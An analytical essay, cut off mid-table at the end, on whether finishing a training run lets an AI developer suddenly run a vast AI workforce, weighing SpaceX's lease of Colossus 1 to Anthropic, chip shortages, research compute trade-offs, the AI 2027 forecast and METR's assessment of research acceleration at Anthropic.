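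The 90-day clause would let SpaceX take the cluster back. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and the company told investors that it could return the capacity to its own projects if needed. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a reason to emphasize this, since it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contract because its business didn't depend on it.

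### Why SpaceX had a cluster to spare

Musk explained that SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2" (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). A month later, Bloomberg published a less flattering account. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses at once but ran into communication delays between Colossus 1 and the other two. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the sites were more than 10 miles apart and that an aging network and a mixture of chips made the problem worse.

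Network delays between sites matter much less for serving than for training. Ten miles of fiber delays a signal by less than a tenth of a millisecond, which no customer would notice, and Claude can also run separately at each site. In training, chips may have to exchange data many times in every step, so small delays add up, and old network equipment can add far more delay than the fiber does.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* puts more weight on the mixture of chips. It cites a report in which the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities argued that the newer chips had to wait for the older ones during training. It also repeats a claim that xAI was using 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

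The mix of chips can't explain a difference that large. By Epoch AI's figures, the 30,000 newer chips provide 76,000 of the cluster's 276,000 H100-equivalents. If they ran only as fast as H100s, the cluster would lose 46,000 H100-equivalents, or 17%. A cluster that would otherwise have reached 40% of its theoretical computing power would still reach about 33%. The company could also have left the newer chips out, since by February 2025 it had reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. If the 11% figure is right, most of the loss must have come from the network, the software or idle time.

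Ludlow reports that SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 to run Grok as well as to develop it, so the case doesn't clearly show that a cluster can be poor for training and still good for serving. The chips probably served Claude well enough, since Anthropic greatly enlarged its agreements with SpaceX over the following months. Anthropic may have had better software, or the trouble may have been specific to Grok.

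It is also uncertain whether the whole cluster had been used for training. SpaceXAI's announcement, reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl's First Memphis Data Center*, listed inference among the jobs Colossus 1 was built for. Around the time of the deal, the company withdrew one of its cheaper models, Grok 4.1 Fast, with less than two weeks' notice, and Willison asked whether it had been serving such models from Colossus 1. If so, some of the chips went from serving Grok to serving Claude, with no conversion from training. Others may have been idle, since SpaceX described what it was renting out as "unused compute capacity".

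### Who uses the chips now

Most of the capacity seems to serve customers. Anthropic said the added compute would directly improve service for Pro and Max subscribers. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, wrote that Anthropic would use it for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* says the compute would go "primarily" to inference for subscribers. None of these sources gives a percentage. Even if every chip in Memphis serves customers, Anthropic could have moved other chips from serving to research, so its total serving capacity may have grown by less than the cluster's size.

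The lease is good evidence that a cluster of this size can start serving a frontier model within weeks. Those weeks included giving another company access to the data center, a step that a developer using its own cluster could skip. But Claude already ran on Nvidia chips, and SpaceXAI had moved its training elsewhere before the deal. A developer that first had to adapt its software to unfamiliar chips or clear training off its cluster could take longer.

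The lease is much weaker evidence that new models will suddenly become a workforce. SpaceXAI gave up Colossus 1 after it had a newer cluster to train on, and Grok 5 was still in training on that newer cluster in May. The old cluster was then used to serve Claude, which Anthropic was already serving to many customers on other chips. Other aging training clusters could also move to serving when their replacements are ready, rather than when a particular model is finished.

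SpaceX also rents out its newer hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of that cluster alongside SpaceXAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 of SpaceX's chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from these two customers, and that Musk had warned that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI. A developer with a freed cluster may therefore earn more by renting it to a competitor than by running copies of its own model.

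## Check whether demand or capacity sets the limit

In spring 2026 SpaceX had a spare cluster, while Anthropic was limiting how much its paying customers could use. Freeing 100,000 chips would have had very different effects at the two companies. A developer with more demand than it can serve can use each freed chip to serve customers as soon as the model is loaded. If customers already have all the AI labor they want at the current price, the developer has to lower the price, find new uses for the labor or keep the chips on research.

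### How price connects the two cases

Few markets fit either description perfectly, because a lower price usually attracts more use. Economists describe the response with an elasticity, e, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, then to sell more output a developer has to change its price as follows:

new price ÷ old price = (new output ÷ old output)^(−1/e)

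Suppose a freed cluster lets a developer run 20% more workers. If e is 2, the developer can sell all the workers' output by cutting the price by 9%, and its revenue rises by 10%. If e is 0.5, it has to cut the price by 31% and its revenue falls by 17%, so it would do better to leave the cluster in research.

When a developer is rationing its customers, some of them would buy more at the current price, so the developer can use its first extra chips to serve them without cutting the price.

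Even if demand were weak, few chips would sit completely idle. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, less than a tenth of the rent for an H100. A company already committed to paying the rent gains from any work that earns more than the electricity costs. Weak demand would therefore show up mainly as falling prices and chips rented out to competitors, while a shortage would show up as rationing, rising rents and quick use of any new supply.

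### Signs of a shortage

In late March 2026, some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, an interview with AI policy researcher Lennart Heim. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate plans. Axios also reported outages.

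Usage limits alone don't prove that chips are scarce. Heim points out that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so a company charging a flat $20 a month has to limit use. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 partly for this reason. The company said a small fraction of users were running Claude around the clock, according to SuperDataScience's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks*.

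Tighter limits at peak hours are better evidence of a shortage, since a provider with spare chips all day would have little reason to impose them. But they suggest a shortage for only part of the day. A freed cluster would be in heavy use at peak hours and perhaps mostly idle at night, unless customers left agents running on work that could wait.

Developers can also ration computing by using less of it on each task. Weeks before the complaints, the head of Claude Code said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends only some questions to a model that thinks for a long time. If a developer has been saving computing this way, it might use a freed cluster to give existing users better answers rather than to run more workers.

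Other companies were short of chips too. OpenAI paused sign-ups for its video generator, Sora, to free chips for other work, then began closing it as the number of developers using Codex each week reached four million. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked compute, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. Microsoft's GitHub temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant, SuperDataScience reports.

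Signs of a shortage continued through the year. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July, Microsoft was giving chips to its own Copilot products before its cloud customers. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in October the company's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft's cloud business had grown 48% in a year, and some capacity it expected from other companies had arrived late. Hood had a reason to stress demand, since Microsoft was planning about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026. But a company gives up revenue when it makes cloud customers wait, so the waiting is harder to explain as salesmanship.

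Google's position is less clear. Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* reports that in spring 2025 Google was moving more capacity to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and xAI was moving compute to inference because of demand for Grok 3 in India. Google's 2026 deal to rent chips from SpaceX suggests a shortage, since Google already owned more AI compute than any other company. But Google also rents chips to others and does a lot of research, so we can't infer from the deal how much more Gemini its customers wanted.

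*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their much larger projects lagged. At Colossus 1's power per chip, such a site would hold about 15,000 to 22,000 chips. Companies seeking sites that small could probably have used 100,000 freed chips.

Epoch AI also found that the price of chip time rose by about 30% in early 2026. Rents for existing chips usually fall as better ones arrive, so this is strong evidence that chips were scarce. It is weaker evidence that customers wanted more AI labor, because developers also rent chips for research. Anthropic put less than a third of its compute spending into serving customers in the first half of 2026, while it was rationing their access, so the shortage they experienced was partly the company's own choice. Customers may be waiting for the chips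 in a freed cluster, but researchers probably are too.

### Use is growing faster than capacity

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, was growing about tenfold.

These figures don't prove a shortage, because providers did process all those tokens. Smaller and more efficient models, or less idle time on the chips, could account for the difference. As the estimates for Kimi K2.6 showed, the newest Nvidia chips alone could have handled all that traffic, at least for short or medium-length requests.

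Coding agents with long inputs could change that. The world had about 30 million software engineers in 2025, and in one survey 47% of developers used AI every day. Epoch AI calculates that these daily users would need 200 million output tokens a second if they all used as many as Meta's employees, and 4 billion if they all used as many as Apple's most generously funded engineers. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the same Nvidia chips could generate only 500 million a second. The 4 billion figure overstates current use, because it is based on Apple's spending limit and assumes that engineers spend all of it on a cheap model.

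For a freed cluster, the growth rate of demand matters more than the exact size of demand. If use grows tenfold a year, it rises by 20% in about 29 days. A cluster that added 20% to a developer's fleet could be full by then, even if there was no unmet demand on the first day.

### Signs of weak or uncertain demand

SpaceX's leases show that a developer can have chips its own products don't need. A freed cluster leased out this way would still do useful work, but it would run another company's model, and the two companies would have to negotiate a deal first.

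The limit also varied between products and from month to month. When Anthropic reduced usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, Axios reports. OpenAI had more compute, as Heim notes, but it was also about to give up Sora, which is apparently why it had enough chips for the higher limits. In May, Anthropic eased its limits when it announced the Colossus 1 deal.

Anthropic's growth had slowed by the third quarter, although its compute spending had risen sharply. This is roughly what we would expect if demand had become the limit. But much of the new compute may have gone to research, and a single quarter is limited evidence.

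Amodei has warned that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and that the purchase would bankrupt the company if demand fell short. According to Axios, he has signaled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than take that risk. Heim describes the same problem for builders, who want exactly as much capacity as they will need but can't forecast how much that is.

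Kahn reports from Anthropic's S-1 that the company has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion from the same filing, presumably because the totals include different deals. According to Herrera, Anthropic has promised Microsoft alone at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, however much computing it uses. At the third quarter's rate of spending, $475 billion would pay for 12 years of compute, so the company is counting on a lot of growth.

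Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered, less than it earned in the second quarter. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

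| | Anthropic owes suppliers | Customers owe Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At least $475 billion | About $10.8 billion |
| Length | One to 20 years for most deals | Often no long-term commitment |
| If use falls | Much of it still due | Many can cut back or leave |

Companies have to describe their risks in an S-1, so these warnings don't mean demand has fallen short. They do help explain the shortage, because a developer that fears being left with unused chips orders too few and has to ration when demand turns out higher than expected. If demand turned out lower, the chips it had ordered years earlier would keep arriving, and a freed cluster would add to a surplus.

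### How quickly customers can use more AI labor

Rationed customers can use more AI labor immediately because they have already built AI into their work. New uses take longer. An insurer that wants an AI to handle claims has to give it access to files and payment systems, decide which claims it may settle alone, arrange for someone to check the results, and determine who pays when it makes a mistake. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but the insurer's lawyers and regulators still have to agree to the arrangement.

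Checking AI work could require a lot of people. If a person needs ten minutes to check each hour of work, one checker can keep up with six AI workers, and a million AI workers would need about 170,000 full-time checkers. If other AIs did most of the checking and people looked at only a tenth of the work, about 17,000 would be enough.

Critics of Karnofsky's scenario, in which human-level AI arrives by 2036, doubt that anyone could manage or use hundreds of millions of new workers within a year. A manager who suddenly received even a thousand knowledge workers would have to define their jobs, put someone in charge of each group and stop them from duplicating each other's work. Much of their output would be designs and plans, which earn little until somebody builds prototypes, runs trials, satisfies regulators and finds buyers. Competitors might catch up with the first developer in six months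 to two years, before much of this work had earned money.

The management half of the objection is weaker. If an AI can do any desk job, it can do a manager's, so some copies could supervise the others. Companies would also have had years to practice with less capable agents, and scientific research may divide into separate projects more easily than most office work.

AI workers may also be so cheap that a company can afford to waste most of their time. At $5 an hour, a company could throw away nine tenths of the work and each useful hour would still cost only $50, about the low end of an engineer's pay. This wouldn't apply if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as Ord expects. Cheap supervisors also wouldn't make a clinical trial or a regulator's decision much faster, so the objection still applies to work that depends on either.

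Some customers have already taken on a lot of AI labor quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $6 to $60 for an hour of software work, the extra $21 billion a year would buy as much work as 175,000 to 1.75 million full-time workers do. This conversion is rough because many customers use Claude for other things and some of the work is wasted. But the rationing at the end of the quarter suggests that customers would have bought more.

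By the earlier estimates, the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra could run 350,000 to 21 million AI workers, roughly two to 12 times as many as Anthropic's customers added in that quarter. Customers could plausibly take on a workforce near the bottom of that range within a few months. To take on hundreds of millions of workers, they would have to absorb AI labor more than a hundred times as fast as they did then, or take many years.

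### Renting more than the training cluster

If demand were high enough, a developer could use other companies' chips as well as its own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends mainly on how quickly buyers put new chips into operation. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide if buyers took three months, or about 12 million if they took six.

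On the higher total, about 10 million H100-equivalents were outside the five largest developers, or 40 times as many as OpenAI used to train Astra. Renting a million of them at $3 an hour would cost about $2.2 billion a month, compared with the $3.3 billion a month that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A developer with a far more valuable model could afford that and could probably outbid many existing users. But its bids would push up the price, and the owners might not want to rent.

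Contracts would probably slow the developer down first. SuperDataScience reports that companies can no longer count on getting H100s from Amazon, Microsoft or Google without a reservation. The developer would have to wait for other customers' contracts to end or pay those customers to give up their chips. Cloud companies that develop their own AI might also refuse. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Microsoft did when it put Copilot first. Anthropic got Colossus 1 within weeks, but from one owner with a large cluster to spare.

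Security could add to the delay. Each new site needs a copy of the model's parameters, and anyone who stole that copy could run the model. A careful developer would inspect a site before sending a copy there, which takes longer with dozens of small providers than with one large one. Security concerns haven't stopped Anthropic from running Claude in its competitors' data centers. Anthropic also has software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but says it took "years of significant investment" to build. A developer without such software could use only part of the world's supply of AI chips.

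Money seems to be a smaller obstacle to renting existing chips than to building new data centers. Of the nearly $50 billion in debt that Epoch AI traced for Anthropic, $34.5 billion was for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Lenders were to release that money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrived. The rest was for five data center projects. In most of these deals, Broadcom or Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

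Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, questioned whether enough capital exists for every company's plans. Even with enough capital, construction takes time. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists shortages of equipment and labor and delays in getting permits. Once a building is ready, installation can be quick. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to start earning money from newly delivered hardware, and later that year that it needed only weeks.

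On the first day, a developer would have its own chips and whatever it could rent at short notice. Within months it might rent several times as much compute as its training cluster provides, and new data centers would mostly come later. But the amount left to rent may shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then a developer would have far fewer chips to rent from others, and its own research chips would be a much more important source of extra AI labor.

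## Judge the developer's own research separately

A developer's managers can reassign a freed cluster to the company's own research without finding customers, cutting prices or waiting for an insurer's lawyers. They can also use a new model for that research before the company releases it.

The new agents would also join a much smaller workforce. A frontier lab has a few thousand researchers and the agents they already use, while the 100,000 H100s that would add only 20% to a large inference fleet could run 600,000 to 1.5 million AI workers. The cluster could therefore multiply the lab's own workforce many times, even though it would hardly change what customers can get. But the AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

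### A workforce 100,000 times larger

For a lab with 1,000 employees, Planned Obsolescence's 100,000-fold increase would mean 100 million AI workers, the same number that Davidson gave to 80,000 Hours. This assumes that the training run frees enough computing power to run that many copies, and that the lab is willing to use all of it for them. It also assumes that each copy can do everything an employee does, and that the lab had hardly any AI workers before.

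The frontier labs together had roughly 10,000 employees in 2025, not all of them researchers, by Epoch AI's estimate. Dividing the earlier estimates of AI workers by that number gives:

| Chips | AI workers | AI workers per employee |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's serving chips, October 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | 700 (40 to 30,000) |
| The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra | 350,000 to 21 million | 35 to 2,100 |
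| Karnofsky's assumed training run, spread over a year | 950 million | 95,000 |

Only Karnofsky's run comes close to 100,000 AI workers per employee, and it would take about 1,100 times as much computation as Astra's. The claim is more plausible for a single lab, which has fewer employees than all the labs together. If the lab had a quarter of the 10,000 employees, Astra's cluster could run up to 8,400 AI workers for each one, about a twelfth of what Planned Obsolescence claimed. The top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI would then pass 100,000, but the median would give only 2,800.

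Labs also already use AI labor in their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about one agent per person running around the clock. The ratio doesn't mean the agents did three times as much useful work as the people.

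### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how the leading company would divide its computing and called the result a best guess.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
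| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

By late 2027 the company has about 15 million H100-equivalents. Dean keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6% because the company already has plenty of research labor, and more would leave too few chips for experiments.

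According to Dean's summary, that 6% could run about 1 million copies, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. The detailed table for the same quarter lists only 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed on the same scale. The summary's workforce would produce 2.6 times as much text as the table's. By the METR conversion, the table's workforce is equivalent to 2.8 million to 28 million workers.

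Dean expects this workforce to run mostly on chips designed for inference while the company continues post-training its largest model on other hardware, so the workforce doesn't depend on a freed cluster. The number of copies doubles during 2027, from 300,000 to 600,000, and their total output rises 3.7-fold, which is fast growth but not a sudden jump when a training run ends.

Nearly all of the scenario's acceleration during 2027 comes from the AIs becoming superintelligent, not from the number of copies. Early in the year, 300,000 copies working at about 20 times human speed make research only four times as fast. By the end of the year, there are twice as many copies, each about twice as fast, and research is 2,000 times as fast.

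We can check some of the early figures. Dean put the share of the company's computing used to serve customers in 2025 at 30%, but OpenAI used about half of its own for that. The 2024 figure of 4% for experiments also looks low, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. Dean's "training runs" include models that OpenAI never released, so the categories don't match exactly. But if experiments already used a large share of the chips, a lab has less room to increase that share when AI systems start working as researchers.

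The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in early 2027. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of late 2029 for a similar milestone, an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that median to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. A reply on the project's blog also admits that the scenario overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025.

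Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a larger change in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that assessment to calculate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

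### Researchers need experiments

AI research depends heavily on trial and error. A researcher who has an idea for improving training tries it on small models, then on larger ones, and often finds that the idea doesn't work. If a lab takes chips from these tests to run more AI systems as researchers, it gets more ideas but tests fewer of them.

Dean's figures illustrate the problem. In 2024 OpenAI had an estimated 10,000 H100s for experiments, or about ten per employee if it had 1,000 employees. The forecast for late 2027 has about nine H100-equivalents per AI copy. But each copy thinks about 32 times as fast as a person, so for the same amount of thought it has less than a thirtieth of the computing for experiments that an employee had in 2024. This is true even though experiments' share of computing rises from 4% to 35%, and the total is much larger.

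Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents the trade-off with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling a lab's labor alone speeds up software progress (better algorithms and training methods) by 46%. If the lab has to halve its experiments to double its labor, the speedup is only 7%.

Suppose a lab uses one unit of chips to run agents and ten for experiments, and a finished training run frees another five. By this formula, if the lab uses all five for agents and its useful labor rises sixfold, progress becomes 2.7 times as fast. If it uses them for experiments, progress becomes 1.2 times as fast. Agents are the better choice as long as running six times as many raises useful labor by at least 40%.

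That test seems easy to pass, but the same reasoning would apply before the run ended. Moving five of the ten experiment units to agents would nearly double the pace of progress, even without a freed cluster. A lab that hasn't done this presumably doubts that more agents would add much useful labor, or thinks its experiments are worth more than the formula implies. The formula also becomes less believable for very large changes. By the formula, a 100,000-fold increase in labor would make progress more than 500 times as fast with no extra experiments, which would require workers to learn vastly more from each experiment.

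Estimates of how much labor a given speedup requires vary. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that research would go twice as fast when AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which is also what Greenblatt's formula gives. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks doubling the pace at which models improve may now take about ten times as much labor. Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate further.

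This is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. Cotra warns against imagining it as a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one. So the number of copies a cluster can run is a poor guide to how much faster research would go.

Defenders of a large AI research workforce can reply that better researchers need fewer chips. Such researchers could choose experiments more carefully, answer questions with smaller models, or work out in theory what others would test by trial and error. They could also write faster code, so the same chips run more tests.

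The evidence is best for code and for keeping experiments running. OpenAI says its agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Researchers now ask for help less often in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so its agents may not have been the main reason.

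There is less evidence that AI chooses better experiments. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's research agents produced, and people set the research priorities. Smaller tests are also limited because an improvement that works on a small model can disappear on a large one. OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on progress and expects it may matter more as AI removes the others.

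### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Some research needs no experiments. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

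The agents worked 880,000 hours in total, the same number that 440 people work in a year. OpenAI assembled this labor in less than four days, without hiring or training anyone. This comes closer than any other 2026 evidence to the sudden workforce that the freed-cluster claim describes.

But it probably took only a small part of a training cluster. Ten thousand agents running day and night count as 30,000 workers, which would need 2,000 to 5,000 H100s at the earlier rates. Hard mathematics may take far more computing per hour than ordinary software work. Even if it took ten times as much, the agents would have needed 20,000 to 50,000 H100s, no more than a fifth of the roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to train Astra. OpenAI could have taken that many from its existing research or serving chips.

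The proof came out in the same month as Astra, which is consistent with a burst of labor after a training run. But a lab that needs so few chips can arrange such a burst whenever it has a suitable model and problem. Proofs are especially suitable because agents can check their own work without running experiments. It is also unclear how much of the method the agents found for themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

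### Agents in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's data on its researchers covers months of ordinary work rather than a single project. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, Tunguz (2026) reads the company's chart as showing that the median researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026. By mid-August, the median was over $600, and one researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 a day, at the prices a customer would pay.

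The median rose about 40-fold in less than five months, doubling roughly every four weeks. By unofficial estimates, the main stage of Astra's training fell between January and July, so most of the growth came while the training cluster was busy. If OpenAI had needed a freed cluster for this growth, it should have come after the training.

The agents were apparently still using few of the company's chips. The published figures imply that the average researcher used at least $940 of inference a day. If the average was $2,000 and the research organization had 3,000 people, their use would come to about $2.2 billion a year at customer prices, or 4% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. Dean's forecast for that year was also 4%.

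On these assumptions, OpenAI could have run several times as many agents by moving a modest number of chips from other work. It either valued the other work more or couldn't yet use that many agents. The need for human supervision may be part of the reason, since over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

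The low end of the estimate for Astra's cluster is 350,000 AI workers, or about 117 for each of 3,000 researchers to supervise. If each worker did one such task a day and half the tasks needed ten minutes of help, each researcher would spend almost ten hours a day helping. Agents could take over this supervision only if they could give the help that people give now.

A security restriction in August was also an unplanned test of what happens to chips when a project releases them. Early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, so OpenAI limited the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of this computing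 before the restriction and that the total fell by only about 2%.

So OpenAI had other research ready for almost all of those chips within a week. This is good evidence that a lab can reassign research chips quickly, and that other training and experiments will compete for a freed cluster. But the figures cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't show how a lab would divide the chips between experiments and agents if it wanted more of both.

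### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI labor speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

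The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

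METR's results look more like sustained growth than a leap. Anthropic's unreleased models show faster progress continuing, which a single jump would not explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no other change in pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

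AECI measures how good the models are, not how many agents are working. If Anthropic had used a freed cluster to run a huge workforce of agents for two weeks, the effect on its models might have appeared months later or been too small to notice. METR's assessment therefore can't rule out short bursts of labor. But the doubled pace is an average over about a year, so a single burst at the end of a training run is unlikely to have caused it.

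METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. This suggests that AI labor can speed up research considerably before it can do the whole job. METR found that AI still couldn't, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the idea that a shortage of experiments will soon stop progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

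Tadepalli disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Counting the likely growth in experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Roughly, if labor and experiment compute grew by the same factor, labor would get 55% of the credit under Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

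Anthropic's accounts give this some support. The company's compute spending, excluding the cost of serving customers, rose from about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase includes training as well as experiments, and it isn't clear how fast the spending was growing before. But Anthropic was evidently adding research chips at the same time as AI labor, so its doubled pace is weak evidence for what a lab could achieve by running far more agents on chips taken from its experiments.

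## Work out the size and speed of the jump

The jump factor, J, is the amount of AI labor a developer can run just after a training run ends, divided by the amount it could run just before. It depends on the fleet, the freed cluster and the new model's running costs:

J = (I + r × c × F) ÷ (k × I)

- I is the number of chips already serving users.
- F is the number of chips in the final training run.
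- r is the share of those chips that the developer releases for serving. If half go straight to new experiments, r is 0.5.
- c is the share of the released capacity that is usable for serving. It can exceed 1 if the training cluster has newer chips that serve models unusually well.
- k is the computing the new model needs to finish a unit of work, divided by what the old model needed.

The formula assumes that the developer loads the new model onto every serving chip and has enough work for all of them. If demand is weak, J is an upper limit.

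### OpenAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents serving users and the same number doing research. At the 2024 share of research spending, a final run lasting three months would occupy 38% of the research chips, or 334,000. With r, c and k all at 1:

J = (870,000 + 334,000) ÷ 870,000 ≈ 1.4

If OpenAI stopped all its research and used every chip for serving, J would be 2.

J depends heavily on how a developer divides its chips between research and inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. That gives a J of about 2.1 if only the final run's chips are freed and 3.8 if all research chips are. Anthropic reportedly spent about $6.5 billion on research and $2.4 billion on inference in the first half of 2026, which gives similar figures if its final run took the same share of research spending.

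| Research chips per serving chip | J, final run freed | J, all research chips freed |
|---|---|---|
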